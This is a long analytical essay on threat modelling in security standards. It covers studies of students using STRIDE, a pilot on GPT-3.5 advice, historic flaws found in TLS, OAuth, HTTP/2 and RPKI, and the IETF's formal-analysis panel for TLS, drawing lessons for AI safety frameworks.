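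In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen watched 57 final-year master's students apply STRIDE to an online newspaper system over three years of a university course. In the first two years, 41 students worked in ten teams on a version with no security features. Two experts marked the results against the catalogue.

The average team spent 25 person-hours on the analysis. It found 21 real threats, missed 39 and reported five that were wrong. Teams found 1.8 real threats per hour spent looking for them, or 0.9 per hour including time spent on diagrams and paperwork. Teams that spent longer didn't find more. The best team found 53 real threats and missed two, but also reported 15 that were wrong. The worst found eight and missed 52.

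In the third year, 16 students analysed a version with logins and access controls and found 0.5 threats an hour. Across the three years, 19% to 24% of the threats students reported were wrong, and the students missed 64% to 69% of the real ones.

The students didn't find the method hard and didn't seem to realise how much they had missed. In the first two years, teams that rated the search for threats as more difficult tended to find more of them. A company's assurance that its analysis went smoothly is therefore not good evidence that the analysis was thorough.

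Professionals might do better than these students because they have more experience and would know their own systems. But the students had three lectures of two and a half hours each as preparation, while Scandariato and colleagues cite a report that most practitioners at Microsoft had at most two hours of training in threat modelling. The marking was also generous in one respect. The experts counted a threat as missed only if it was in the catalogue, so teams lost no marks for overlooking kinds of attack that nobody had yet described.

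Later work compared going through the diagram part by part with going through it one interaction between parts at a time. Tuma and Scandariato ran this experiment with 110 students in 2018. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) repeated it with 45 students, who analysed a home monitoring system, mostly in pairs. In the original, 62% of the threats reported by students going part by part were real, compared with 58% for those going by interaction. In the replication, the figures were 40% and 43%.

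Neither experiment found a significant difference between the methods in accuracy or speed, but the repeat was too small to show that the methods are equally good. The 2018 experiment found a difference in how many threats the students missed, but Mbaka and Tuma didn't measure that, so their repeat can't confirm it. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (Tuma and Mbaka, 2022) describes a plan for a further replication but reports no results.

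Accuracy in the repeat was low partly because a threat without a description or assumptions could be marked wrong. One pair submitted 70 threats, of which 63 were wrong. Mbaka and Tuma graded students only on participation to discourage padding, because students who expect marks for results submit more threats and more false ones. A regulator who rewards companies for long lists of threats should also expect more false threats.

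### Advice from a language model

A language model can produce a list of threats in seconds, but someone still has to decide which ones are real. Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, studied that decision in a pilot with 41 students. Each student judged 20 threats to two common software tasks, and half of the threats were bogus. Some students had a diagram of the system, some could ask OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for advice, some had both, and some had neither.

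| Help available | Real threats accepted, out of 10 | Bogus threats accepted, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7.4 | 3.1 |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.4 | 4.7 |
| Diagram and GPT-3.5 | 8.1 | 7.4 |

The students with GPT-3.5 accepted more of the real threats and more of the bogus ones. Those with both kinds of help were worst at telling them apart, accepting bogus threats almost as often as real ones. Each group had only about ten students, so much of this could be chance. Mbaka and Tuma designed the pilot to prepare for a study of professionals.

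GPT-3.5 is also long out of date, so its error rate is weak evidence about the models of 2026. The students' behaviour may be more likely to persist. Every student with access to the model accepted its first answer, and most of them were new to security. A better model makes this habit less harmful, but it also gives people less reason to check the answers.

### What structure buys

None of these experiments included a group that searched for threats without a method, so none directly measures what structure adds. The closest is a small comparison within the newspaper study. In the third year, Scandariato and colleagues had four teams write security requirements for logins and access both before and after they used STRIDE.

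Before the STRIDE analysis, all four teams neglected logins, though the assignment explicitly asked about them. They wrote rules about what "customers" and "advertisers" could do without considering how the system would identify them. They covered creating and updating information but not deleting it, and had no backup if an access rule failed. After the analysis, the teams asked for passwords that are hard to guess, sessions that expire and monitoring for suspicious login attempts. They also considered how customers could tell the real site from a fake, and added backup protections such as encrypting stored data.

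Some of the improvement probably came from working on the same system a second time, and four teams is a very small sample. But the students' initial omissions came from assuming that a safeguard existed, and a list of questions is good at preventing such omissions. Someone writing an AI safety framework could just as easily assume that the tests measure what they are meant to measure. STRIDE wouldn't catch that assumption, because its six categories, like most of RFC 3552, are about attackers.

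Even with a good list, a competent analyst working alone will probably miss many threats. In the newspaper study, Scandariato and colleagues found no single threat that teams repeatedly missed in the two categories with the most omissions. If the teams' omissions were unrelated, two average teams would together find about 59% of the threats and three would find about 74%, compared with 36% for one. The real gain would be smaller because the teams had the same teachers and used the same catalogue. An AI company's own staff would share even more blind spots, so a second analysis is worth more if it comes from outside the company.

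## Security flaws found in internet protocols after deployment

When someone finds a serious flaw in a protocol already in use, they can check whether the original threat analysis predicted the flaw, ruled it out of scope or missed it. Four protocols allow a good comparison. TLS encrypts web traffic, OAuth lets one website use a person's account at another, HTTP/2 carries web pages, and RPKI helps networks avoid sending traffic to the wrong place.

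### TLS renegotiation

A TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which a browser and a server agree on encryption keys and the server proves its identity. In November 1996 Netscape added a feature called renegotiation to SSL 3.0, the direct ancestor of TLS. It let either side start a second handshake on the same connection. For example, a server could use renegotiation when a visitor moved from a public page to one that required a digital identity card. The second handshake ran inside the encryption of the first, but nothing else tied them together, so the server couldn't tell whether the same person had taken part in both.

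Marsh Ray, of the security company PhoneFactor, discovered how to exploit this gap. Suppose Alice visits her bank's website over café Wi-Fi that an attacker controls.

1. Alice's browser sends its opening message to the bank, and the attacker holds it back.
2. The attacker opens his own TLS connection to the bank and sends most of a request, such as an order to pay him. He ends it with an unfinished line that tells the server to ignore whatever comes next on that line.
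3. He then passes Alice's handshake to the bank through his own connection. Her browser sees an ordinary first handshake, while the bank sees a renegotiation.
4. Alice's browser asks for a page and sends the cookie that proves she has logged in. The server joins this to the attacker's request. The unfinished line swallows the name of the page she wanted, and her cookie authorises the payment.

*Renegotiating TLS* (Ray and Dispensa, 2009) reported working attacks on then-recent versions of the web servers Apache and Microsoft IIS. The attacks succeed even though the attacker can't read anything a user sends or receives after the handshake.

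TLS 1.2 was only 15 months old when the renegotiation flaw became public. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.2* (Dierks and Rescorla, 2008) includes an appendix of security analysis that assumes an attacker who can capture, modify, delete and replay messages. The appendix covers attempts to force a connection back to an older version, the resumption of earlier sessions and denial of service, but it does not mention renegotiation and so missed the flaw. Dierks and Rescorla also wrote that the channel "is secure against man-in-the-middle attacks" whenever the server has proved its identity, which would have reassured anyone looking for the flaw.

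The author's lack of training is an unlikely explanation, since Rescorla had co-written the IETF's guidelines on threat analysis five years earlier. The threat model was also strong enough. The flaw was in how TLS interacted with the programs built on it. *History of the TLS Authentication Gap Bug*, by Ray and Dispensa, notes that "renego" appears only twice in the SSL 3.0 specification. Many programmers didn't know that renegotiation existed. Code that was safe with SSL 2.0 became vulnerable when it ran on a newer TLS library, even though the code itself hadn't changed. The paper also cites earlier research on a similar gap in PEAP, a network login protocol, so specialists could have known about this kind of attack.

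Ray, his colleague Steve Dispensa and several technology companies secretly began work on a repair for the flaw, which had been in the design for 13 years. They called the effort Project Mogul. According to Betanews' *Indiscreet tweet trips awareness of Web SSL vulnerability*, a researcher at the software company SAP then found the same problem independently and described it on an IETF mailing list. The secrecy ended when a reader announced on Twitter that TLS was cracked.

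The IETF had approved a repair two months later, by early January 2010. The repair, specified in *Transport Layer Security (TLS) Renegotiation Indication Extension* (Rescorla, Ray and colleagues, 2010), made each side repeat a fingerprint of the previous handshake when it renegotiated. In the café, the bank would expect a fingerprint of the attacker's handshake, which Alice's browser wouldn't have. Ray and Dispensa estimated that the change would take a few hundred lines of code. They had also considered a technically cleaner repair, but it changed the cryptographic calculations, and some sites couldn't have installed it for years.

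The repair had to work with old software. Some older servers wrongly broke off the connection if a browser sent them an extension, so Rescorla and colleagues added a second signal, formatted as an encryption option, that those servers would ignore. Browsers also could not tell whether an unrepaired server was vulnerable or had switched renegotiation off. Refusing to connect to any unrepaired server would keep a browser's users safe but block many harmless sites.

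In the meantime, websites could turn renegotiation off. Ray and Dispensa estimate that this worked for at least 95% of sites, but the first patches caused failures at the rest, including smart-card systems with millions of cards. *Disabling SSL renegotiation is a crutch, not a fix* (Ristic, 2010) explains that sites that needed the feature had to wait for the IETF and then for their software suppliers. Microsoft described its own fix in *MS10-049* in August 2010. Agreeing on the repair took two months, but installing it everywhere took more than two years. In April 2012, the security company Qualys surveyed popular encrypted sites and gave about half of them an A for their settings. *Announcing SSL Pulse* (Qualys, 2012) reports that 8.5% of these A-grade sites still allowed insecure renegotiation.

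The repair was also vulnerable to an attack known as the triple handshake, which *Transport Layer Security (TLS) Session Hash and Extended Master Secret Extension* (Bhargavan, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2015) describes. The victim connects to a malicious website, which connects to an honest one and arranges for both connections to have the same secret. The attacker then has both sides resume their sessions. Resumption relies on the shared secret and doesn't include anyone's identity, so the two connections end up with identical fingerprints. When the honest server renegotiates, the fingerprint check passes.

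The attack works only if the victim's software accepts a server whose certificate, its proof of identity, changes partway through the connection. In the security section of the 2010 repair, Rescorla and colleagues had warned that such changes might surprise programmers, who could handle them insecurely, and had suggested an option to reject them. They didn't make rejection the default for all programs because that could have broken some that relied on renegotiation to switch certificates. So this time they had identified a condition the attack needed, but not the attack itself, and had left the defence to others.

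### OAuth and the mix-up attack

OAuth 2.0, which the IETF published in October 2012, lets people give one website limited access to their account at another without sharing their password. It received much more analysis than most protocols. *OAuth 2.0 Threat Model and Security Considerations* (Lodderstedt, McGloin and Hunt, 2013), a separate RFC of about 70 pages, covers its threats and countermeasures.

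Three years later, Daniel Fett, Ralf Küsters and Guido Schmitz, then at the University of Trier, published the mix-up attack. They found it while building a mathematical model of OAuth, and researchers at Ruhr University Bochum independently found a closely related attack. Suppose a photo-printing site lets customers fetch their pictures from either of two storage services, one honest and one run by an attacker.

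1. A customer picks the crooked service, or an attacker on the network changes her choice without her noticing. The printing site makes a note of which service it is dealing with and sends her browser there.
2. The crooked service immediately redirects her browser to the honest one.
3. She approves the request. The honest service sends her browser back to the printing site with a one-time code.
4. The printing site looks at its note and takes the code to the crooked service, expecting to exchange it for her pictures.
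5. The crook now has a code for her account at the honest service and can often use it to get in.

The printing site does not check which service issued the code, and the original protocol gave it no way to do so. Lodderstedt, McGloin and Hunt had assumed an attacker with full access to the network and unlimited resources, and had allowed for two of the parties conspiring against the third. But they missed the attack because they did not consider a site that deals with two services and mistakes one for the other. In 2012 a site usually had a fixed relationship with one service, whose address its programmers typed in. The danger grew as sites began to let users log in through a choice of services.

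The repair is small. The service adds its name to the reply, and the site compares it with the note. The IETF standardised this in 2022 and published a full revision of its OAuth security advice in January 2025. Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues write in *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* that the revision draws on practical experience and covers threats that became relevant as OAuth was applied more broadly. They also advise against some uses of OAuth that the original specification allowed. Fett, who helped discover the attack, is a co-author.

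This advice also needed updating almost immediately. Researchers reported two new classes of attack on the OAuth working group's mailing list. One was a set of new mix-up variants, and the other had come up at a meeting the same month the revised advice appeared. *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, 2026) was still being drafted in July 2026. The threat model has therefore been more useful as a document to keep revising than as a forecast.

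### Rapid Reset and MadeYouReset

HTTP/2 lets a browser make many requests over one connection. A server protects itself by limiting how many can be open at once, often to about 100. The browser can cancel a request, for instance when someone closes a tab, and a cancelled request immediately stops counting towards the limit.

From August 2023, attackers tried to knock websites offline by abusing a feature of the web protocol HTTP/2 that lets a browser cancel a request. They sent requests and cancelled each one immediately, as fast as they could. Servers limit how many requests a connection can have open at once, but cancelled requests don't count towards that limit, and the server had already begun work on each one. Google measured a peak of 398 million requests a second. Cloudflare, a company that shields websites from such attacks, measured 201 million, from a network of only about 20,000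 hijacked machines. Google, Cloudflare and Amazon disclosed the attack, known as Rapid Reset, that October. The cancellation feature had been in the HTTP/2 standard since May 2015.

Mike Belshe, Roberto Peon and Martin Thomson included a passage on denial of service in the 2015 specification. They conceded that a server can't guard its processing time as well as its memory, the weakness that Rapid Reset exploits. They listed features an attacker could overuse, such as changes to settings and floods of tiny messages. They wrote that implementers "SHOULD" track the use of these features and set limits, and could close a suspicious connection with an error code called ENHANCE_YOUR_CALM. But they didn't list cancellation, and they gave no numbers for the limits.

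Each maker of server software had to devise its own defence, and many limited how often a client could cancel requests. In August 2025 Gal Bar Nahum, Anat Bremler-Barr and Yaniv Harel of Tel Aviv University published MadeYouReset, an attack that gets around this limit by making the server cancel the requests instead. The attacker sends a valid request and then a deliberately faulty control message, such as one that increases an allowance by zero. The specification requires the server to respond by cancelling the request. The request then stops counting towards the limit on simultaneous requests, but the computers behind the server may keep working on it.

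Jonathan Looney of Netflix had reported a similar trick in 2019, the "reset flood", in which invalid requests cause a server to send a stream of cancellations. So the engineers who fixed Rapid Reset in 2023 could have asked who else was able to cancel a request. Many of them seem to have defended only against the attack they had just seen, and server makers had to issue more patches two years later.

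### RPKI

Networks announce to each other which internet addresses they can deliver traffic to. A network that announces somebody else's addresses, by mistake or on purpose, can attract traffic meant for those addresses. RPKI is a system for catching such announcements. The holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed record of which network may announce it. Other networks run a program called a validator, which collects and checks all the records so that the network's routers can identify legitimate announcements. More than 55% of address blocks have a record, and about 30% of networks check announcements against these records.

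Jacobsen, Kirsch and colleagues (2026), in *The Fault in Our Drafts*, looked for flaws in the roughly 50 RFCs that define RPKI. They generated about 20 million altered records and ran them through the three main validators, which should all give the same result for any record. They found 61 kinds of disagreement and traced 23 to problems in the RFCs and 38 to programmers who had disregarded clear instructions. Combining these results with earlier bug reports and a survey of the live system, they identified 12 flaws in the specifications, eight of them new.

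One flaw lets an attacker who joins RPKI as an ordinary participant delay a validator. The attacker sets up a repository, a server that publishes records, and creates a large number of subordinate repositories that each respond very slowly. The validator has to contact them all before it finishes. One of the three validators times out on a slow repository after 24 seconds, but the other two wait 6 and 15 minutes. In the meantime the network relies on old data, and if that data expires, its routers may accept a false announcement.

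The RPKI specifications had already described part of this problem. One RFC notes that long chains of repositories could stall a validator and proposes a maximum length, but gives no figure. Another calls for "some kind of bound" on the work a validator will do. Jacobsen and colleagues tested the three validators and found maximum chain lengths of 11, 30 and 31. But none of the validators limited how many repositories could branch off from a single repository, so the attack stalled all three.

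Other flaws come from unclear wording. One RFC lists the "fields" that a certificate must contain and forbids any others, but doesn't define "field". Amazon's certificates had the organisation's name inside a permitted field. One validator's programmers counted the name as an extra field, so the validator treated more than 6,000 of Amazon's address blocks as unprotected. Amazon had no obvious way of noticing, because its records worked with other validators. Amazon's problem has since gone away, but the wording hasn't changed, and a second validator now rejects such certificates.

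RPKI also has a rule that is safer not to follow. Validators fetch records over an encrypted connection, and under one RFC they should continue even if the server can't prove its identity, because the records have their own signatures. None of the three validators follows this rule. An older validator did, and someone reported this as a security vulnerability, which received an official number.

Jacobsen and colleagues count any disagreement between validators as a security weakness, even if nobody has shown how to exploit it. This is defensible because the system is meant to give everyone the same answer, but it makes their count larger than a count of working attacks would be. When they checked the live system in January 2025, most of the disagreements they had found in testing did not occur. The few lasting ones affected no more than 16 entries in the validators' lists. They expect more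 problems as more organisations run their own repositories.

Some of the faulty text dates from 2012. One of its contradictions, about which extra items a certificate may contain, has been reported as an erratum but is still there. Jacobsen and colleagues are discussing repairs with the IETF's working group and have meanwhile set up a service that warns operators about inconsistencies.

### What the earlier analyses had covered

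| Flaw | Had the published analysis predicted it? | Time in the specification before discovery |
|---|---|---|
| TLS renegotiation | No, and it called the channel safe | 13 years |
| Triple handshake | Partly: it warned about changing certificates | 4 years |
| OAuth mix-up | No | 3 years |
| Rapid Reset | Partly: it warned about overuse of other features | 8 years |
| MadeYouReset | Partly: the same warning | 10 years |
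| RPKI stalling | Partly: it asked for a limit but gave no number | About 10 years |
| RPKI unclear wording | No | Up to 14 years |

None of the analyses had ruled the flaw out of scope. This may be partly because people are less likely to call something a flaw if the analysis openly excluded it. The "partly" answers also depend on judgement, because with hindsight it is easy to read a general warning as a prediction.

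TLS renegotiation, the triple handshake and the mix-up attack all arose from interactions between parts that were reasonable on their own. So did KRACK, a 2017 attack on Wi-Fi encryption, which mathematical proofs about the individual parts had not revealed. A security section is poorly suited to catching such flaws because its writers analyse their own document, while the attack depends on someone else's. Dierks and Rescorla would have had to think like someone building a shopping website. For an AI company, this suggests that people outside the testing team should also analyse the framework, since a failure could arise from the interaction between the testers' work and that of the team deciding on a release.

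The designers of HTTP/2 and RPKI knew about the danger but left the defence to implementers. This can be sensible, because a small website and Google need different limits, but it fails when implementers lack the time or knowledge to choose. The Trivial File Transfer Protocol (TFTP), which many machines use to start up, has no way to check who is asking for a file, so its safety depends on operators keeping it off the public internet. *SoK* (Fiebig, Lichtblau and colleagues, 2016), a survey of how protocol designs lead to insecure set-ups, cites a 2014 count of more than 600,000 TFTP servers that anyone could reach. A reviewer could catch this kind of gap by asking who will apply each safeguard, at what setting, and what happens if they don't. Reviewers could ask the same questions about a safety framework that promises "appropriate" safeguards.

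The usual threat analysis doesn't cover unclear wording like that in RPKI. Rescorla and Korver's list of attacks doesn't include honest programmers reading the same sentence differently. Jacobsen and colleagues found these flaws by comparing finished programs, but the IETF usually doesn't require any to exist when it first approves a standard. An easier test would be to give the draft to two people separately and ask each what it requires in a few awkward cases. This would also work on a company's policy.

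These cases are all failures, so they can't show whether the IETF's requirement prevented most serious flaws or none. If an author notices an attack while writing the security section and changes the design, there is no flaw to discover later, and the author may never mention the change.

### The cost of adding security late

The repairs to TLS and HTTP/2 took fairly little effort because they changed details of protocols already in use. Adding a layer of security that the original design lacked has taken much longer. Bucknall and colleagues trace several attempts to do this.

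The web's main protocol, HTTP, had no encryption when the IETF published it in 1996. HTTPS, the encrypted version, became a standard in 2000, but for years few sites used it except those that took payments, where the card industry insisted on it. In 2017, half of the most popular websites still used plain HTTP by default. Website owners had to pay for a certificate and found it difficult to install, while staying on plain HTTP did them little harm. HTTPS became widespread only after Let's Encrypt made certificates cheap and simple to get, browsers began to warn people about unencrypted sites, and the US government required HTTPS on all federal websites.

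DNSSEC adds signatures to the directory that translates website names into internet addresses, so that a forger can't send visitors to a fake site. The IETF introduced it in 2005, but adoption is still below 10%. Few site owners sign and few computers check the signatures, so there is little to gain from starting to do either.

IPv6, the successor to the internet's basic addressing protocol, reaches about half of users 28 years after it was standardised. Older equipment can't communicate with it directly, so the first networks to adopt it had to pay for both systems. Its main purpose was to supply more addresses, so its slow adoption is better evidence that basic protocols are hard to replace than that security is hard to add.

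These delays support Bucknall and colleagues' call for early attention to security, but their history leaves out the drawbacks of adding it early. Encryption would have slowed down computers in 1996, and every hobbyist with a web page would have needed a certificate. Plain HTTP may have spread as fast as it did partly because it avoided both problems. Fiebig and colleagues add that strict security can itself make systems less secure when a feature is so complicated that operators leave it off.

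Bucknall and colleagues also describe a more cautious rival to the internet's protocols, a family of protocols called OSI. International standards bodies worked on it in the 1980s with the support of European governments and large computer companies. Their committees tried to complete each specification before anyone had built it, whereas the internet's engineers insisted on working software. The OSI specifications became so complex that companies had trouble making compatible products. By the early 1990s, many of the committees were coordinating their work by email over the internet protocols they meant to replace. OSI struggled because it had to satisfy many competing interests, and a threat analysis is a much smaller burden. But if requiring one delayed a careful standard by several years, everyone could likewise end up using a rival, one that nobody had analysed.

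## Mathematical proofs and expert panels as a condition of approval

Rescorla had helped write the IETF's guidelines on threat analysis and still missed the flaw in TLS renegotiation. Formal analysis depends less on an author noticing flaws, because it uses a mathematical proof or machine search to check whether a protocol keeps stated security properties against a stated attacker. Researchers did much of this work on TLS 1.3, the current version, before the IETF approved it. The TLS working group now has a panel of specialists to advise it on which later changes need more formal analysis.

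### A protocol in three messages

The analyst starts by writing down what the attacker can do, what the protocol should guarantee, and exactly which messages each party sends and accepts.

Suppose Alice and Bob want to be sure they are talking to each other. Each gives out boxes that anyone can snap shut but only their owner can open, which is roughly how public-key encryption works.

1. Alice picks a random number, 417, and sends Bob her name and the number in one of his boxes.
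2. Bob picks his own number, 902, and sends both numbers back in one of Alice's boxes.
3. Alice returns 902 in one of Bob's boxes.

Only Alice could have opened the second box, so Bob concludes that he is talking to her. This is the core of a protocol that Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published in 1978.

The attacker, Mallory, runs the post office, like the attacker in RFC 3552. He can't force a box open, but he has boxes of his own, and people sometimes write to him as an ordinary correspondent. The analyst sets two goals. If Bob finishes the exchange believing that he has been talking to Alice, then Alice must have been talking to Bob. And nobody else may learn 902. A program searches through the moves open to Mallory, including those that mix several conversations, and returns this:

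1. Alice writes to Mallory, sending her name and 417 in one of his boxes.
2. Mallory sends the same contents to Bob in one of Bob's boxes.
3. Bob replies with 417 and 902 in one of Alice's boxes. Mallory can't open it, so he forwards it to her.
4. Alice sees her 417, assumes that 902 is Mallory's number, and returns it in one of Mallory's boxes.
5. Mallory reads 902 and passes it on to Bob.

Bob now believes he is talking to Alice, who doesn't know he is involved. Gavin Lowe published this attack in 1995, when the protocol was 17 years old. He repaired the protocol by putting Bob's name in the second message, so that Alice, who is expecting a reply from Mallory, would stop. A program can prove that no sequence of messages breaks either goal in the repaired version. On harder protocols, it may run indefinitely without an answer.

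If the analyst had assumed that Mallory was an outsider with no boxes of his own, the program would have proved the original version secure.

Tools such as ProVerif and Tamarin work in this symbolic style, which assumes that attackers cannot break the underlying cryptography. Computational proofs instead put an upper bound on the probability that an attacker with limited computing power succeeds. They model real cryptography more closely but usually take more work.

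### A flaw that TLS 1.3 never had

Researchers had mostly examined earlier versions of TLS after they were in use. The working group wanted TLS 1.3 examined while it could still change the design, and the protocol went through 28 drafts before publication in 2018.

Cas Cremers, Marko Horvat, Sam Scott and Thyla van der Merwe modelled the tenth draft in Tamarin and proved that it met its main goals. When they added a feature that the group was planning for the next draft, which let a server ask for the client's certificate later in a connection, Tamarin found an attack.

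Suppose Alice connects to an attacker's server, and the attacker connects to Bob's server. The attacker sets up both connections so that each can be resumed later from a stored secret, and gives the two secrets the same label. When Alice resumes her connection, the attacker forwards her random numbers to Bob and Bob's to her. The two connections have different keys, but the records of their opening messages are now identical. Bob asks the client to prove its identity, and the attacker passes the request to Alice. She signs the record of her conversation with the attacker. Her signature is also valid for Bob's record, so Bob accepts the attacker as Alice.

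People in the working group had already suggested that the signature should cover more of the handshake, and the attack showed that this was necessary. In the next draft, the client also signed the server's "Finished" message, a check value that depends on the connection's keys. As a result, a signature made for the crook's connection is no longer valid on Bob's.

This case is stronger evidence for analysis before approval than word counts of security sections, because the flaw, its discovery and the resulting change are all documented. The triple handshake attack on older versions of TLS used a similar trick, but the fix had to be applied to software already in use.

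The proofs didn't cover an attack on TLS 1.3 that Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron described in 2019 and called Selfie. It applies when two devices share a secret key and either can start a connection. An attacker sends one device's messages back to it, and the device connects to itself but treats the connection as one with its partner. The proofs were based on the assumption that a device using such a key would always be the client or always the server.

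### What the Wi-Fi proof left out

In 2005 Changhua He, John Mitchell and colleagues at Stanford proved the security of the four-message handshake that protects most Wi-Fi networks. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens, of KU Leuven, published KRACK, an attack on the same handshake.

A phone and a router exchange random numbers in the first two messages, and both use them to calculate a key. The router confirms the key in the third message. The phone then installs the key, which means passing it to the software that encrypts traffic, and sends the fourth message as an acknowledgement. To encrypt each packet, the phone combines the key with a counter, so that no two packets get the same scrambling pattern. Installing a key resets the counter.

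Because radio messages often get lost, the router resends the third message if the fourth doesn't arrive, and the standard requires the phone to accept it. Many phones then installed the same key again, which set their counter back to the start and made them reuse old patterns. An attacker could trigger this by blocking the fourth message, letting the phone send some traffic, and waiting for the router to repeat the third. An eavesdropper who can guess the contents of one packet can then read another with the same pattern. Windows and Apple's iOS were safe from this version of the attack because they broke the standard by refusing the repeated message.

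The Stanford proof had established that the key stays secret and that the phone and router each know whom they share it with. Both remained true during the attack. But the proof's model ended once the two sides had agreed on a key, so it could not represent a phone installing the same key twice. Other researchers had proved the encryption secure on the assumption that the counter never repeats under the same key, but nobody had proved that the handshake would prevent such a repeat.

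Cremers, Benjamin Kiesl and Niklas Medinger published a larger model in 2020, when researchers already knew what it had to include. The model covered installation and the counters, and they used it to prove that the patched version resists these attacks.

### The panel that advises on TLS

People keep proposing extensions to TLS 1.3, and any of them could invalidate the existing proofs, so the working group set up the Formal Analysis Triage Team (FATT). The first six volunteers were Cremers, Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Vincent Cheval, Dennis Jackson, Franziskus Kiefer and Douglas Stebila. The working group's chairs choose the team's members in consultation with the group. The process is still developing, and its current rules are in the IETF TLS WG's *tls-fatt*.

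When the working group adopts a draft, the chairs decide whether to send it to the panel and have to tell the group what they decided. A change to the key schedule, the procedure that turns the handshake's secrets into encryption keys, probably should go to the panel, but a change to the format of a debugging log should not. The chairs may wait up to two months before asking the panel, depending on its workload, and typically give it a month to answer.

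The panel can reply that the draft needs no further analysis, or it can recommend updating a pen-and-paper proof or building a model with a particular tool. It also identifies the security properties to check and estimates the work involved. One member, the "point person", explains the advice to the working group. If somebody does an analysis, the panel reviews it during the working group's last call and gives an opinion on whether the draft has the properties its authors claim.

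The panel deliberates in private and publishes its conclusions. At first, it kept its members' names off its advice. In September 2024, Joseph Salowey, one of the chairs, told the mailing list in an exchange titled *FATT Process* that the structure did not allow direct attribution. The rules now require the panel to name everyone who contributes to a report.

The working group can reject any of the panel's advice. If the panel doesn't respond in a reasonable time, the draft moves forward without its advice. So even for TLS, formal analysis is a condition of approval only if the group decides to require it.

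### The complaints of an analyst

Muhammad Usama Sardar, a researcher at TU Dresden, analyses TLS drafts as a member of the working group but is not on the panel. In *Extensions to TLS FATT Process*, Sardar (2026) calls the panel a "historic change" and then lists its problems.

Few people can do the work, because the tools are hard to learn and use, and only a small part of a small research community knows TLS well. Sardar suggests that the panel's members, most of whom are academics, could enlist their students to help.

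Authors and analysts also have different aims, since authors want to convince the group that a draft is ready and analysts look for the rare case in which it fails. Sardar counts any ambiguity in the threat model, the security goals or the protocol diagram as an attack. He warns that the analyst may give up on a draft if its authors take months to answer questions. In his slides for the group's March 2026 meeting, he asked authors to supply a realistic threat model, their security goals and diagrams from the outset.

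Such information can help a draft go through without formal analysis. The first draft on the panel's list let TLS combine certificates with a secret key that the two sides already share. Sardar says that its author, Russ Housley, gave the analysts everything they asked for, and that the draft went through with a small change and no formal analysis.

Sardar also complains that authors can talk to the panel but other members of the working group can't, including those doing the analysis. Their questions go through the chairs, who once passed on "Tamarin-like" as "Tamarin". A draft on password-based connections seemed ready for last call in March, but by May nobody had announced a point person for it. Sardar wants a public mailing list where anyone could question the panel, though he accepts that the panel might not answer. The present rule presumably spares six or so volunteers many emails.

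### The dispute over ML-KEM

The most bitter argument was over a draft by Deirdre Connolly that never went to the panel. TLS has usually used a method called Diffie–Hellman to agree on keys, but a large quantum computer could break it. ML-KEM is a newer method designed to resist quantum computers. Browsers and servers already use a hybrid that runs both methods, while Connolly's draft specifies ML-KEM on its own.

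The draft's first last call ended without consensus in late 2025, and participants asked why the panel had not seen the draft. Salowey (2026) replied for the chairs in February, in *Clarification on the FATT Process*. He wrote that ML-KEM fits into a well-defined place in TLS without changing the protocol, and that the panel exists to assess changes to the protocol, not the merits of an algorithm. The hybrid had not gone to the panel either. Salowey conceded that the chairs had not announced their decision, although their own rules required them to.

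Sardar thought the draft's security section was inadequate and that the panel could have improved it. He doubted that the old machine-checked symbolic proofs of TLS 1.3 still applied, because they depended on a property of Diffie–Hellman that ML-KEM lacks. In Diffie–Hellman, the two sides do the same kind of calculation, and the order in which they combine their contributions doesn't matter. With ML-KEM, one side creates a pair of keys and the other uses the public key to send back a secret.

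Kobeissi, a volunteer, produced a new symbolic proof in *FATT Chance* (2026). It uses ProVerif to model Diffie–Hellman alone, ML-KEM alone and the hybrid of the two, with an attacker free to break any of the cryptographic components. If ML-KEM is used alone and fails, the attacker can read the traffic and, unless the two sides also share a secret key, forge the server's final handshake message. The attacker must break both methods in the same session to defeat the hybrid. The asymmetry itself caused no security problem. *Analysis of Hybrid Key Exchange* (2026), the June revision of the draft that had raised the issue, accepts this.

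Kobeissi also found that reusing an ML-KEM key across connections destroys forward secrecy, the property that a key stolen later can't decrypt earlier conversations. The TLS 1.3 text contained only a "SHOULD NOT" against reusing keys. Preuß Mattsson had complained to the mailing list that "key reuse" could mean at least three things, and that many formal analysts had read TLS 1.3 as requiring a new key every time. If so, those analysts had assumed that programmers wouldn't reuse keys, even though the standard allowed it. The working group later changed the wording to "MUST NOT".

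When the chairs opened a third last call in June, Salowey (2026) listed Kobeissi's model in *WG Last Call* as one of the reasons for trying again, saying it further supported the view that methods like ML-KEM are secure in TLS. Kobeissi opposed publication. Both relied on the same result, that ML-KEM alone is secure if nobody breaks it. The proof can't establish how likely a break is, or whether the IETF should publish a less robust option because some buyers want it. Other standards bodies had asked for a stable document to refer to.

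The chairs declared rough consensus on 19 July. In *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call*, Ivezic (2026) reports that the chairs put support at "roughly 7/10" among established participants and people with demonstrated expertise, and that they refused a European Commission official's request to explain how they had weighed the responses. Sardar said the new version addressed his technical objections, but gave no opinion on whether to publish it.

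By October the draft, *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* (Connolly, 2026), had passed the IESG and was waiting for publication. Its security section cites Kobeissi's proof as evidence that the handshake keeps its security properties. The section also explains that a hybrid survives the failure of one component, but it doesn't state that ML-KEM alone has no second component. The official registry will mark the hybrid as recommended and ML-KEM alone as not evaluated.

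The chairs were right that the draft fitted an existing slot, and they could cite earlier research showing that methods like ML-KEM are secure in TLS. But the machine-checked symbolic proofs had relied on the slot's previous contents, and Kobeissi's new proof appeared only in June, after two last calls. If the chairs had referred the draft to the panel, the question of whether the earlier proofs still held would probably have come up months earlier.

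### Moving to another group

Remote attestation lets a computer prove what hardware and software it is running. A hospital could use it to check a rented server before sending patient records. Hannes Tschofenig, Yaron Sheffer and five others proposed building attestation into TLS. According to Sardar, who did the research, formal analysis revealed vulnerabilities in their draft, and the IETF set up a separate working group, SEAT, to deal with the problem.

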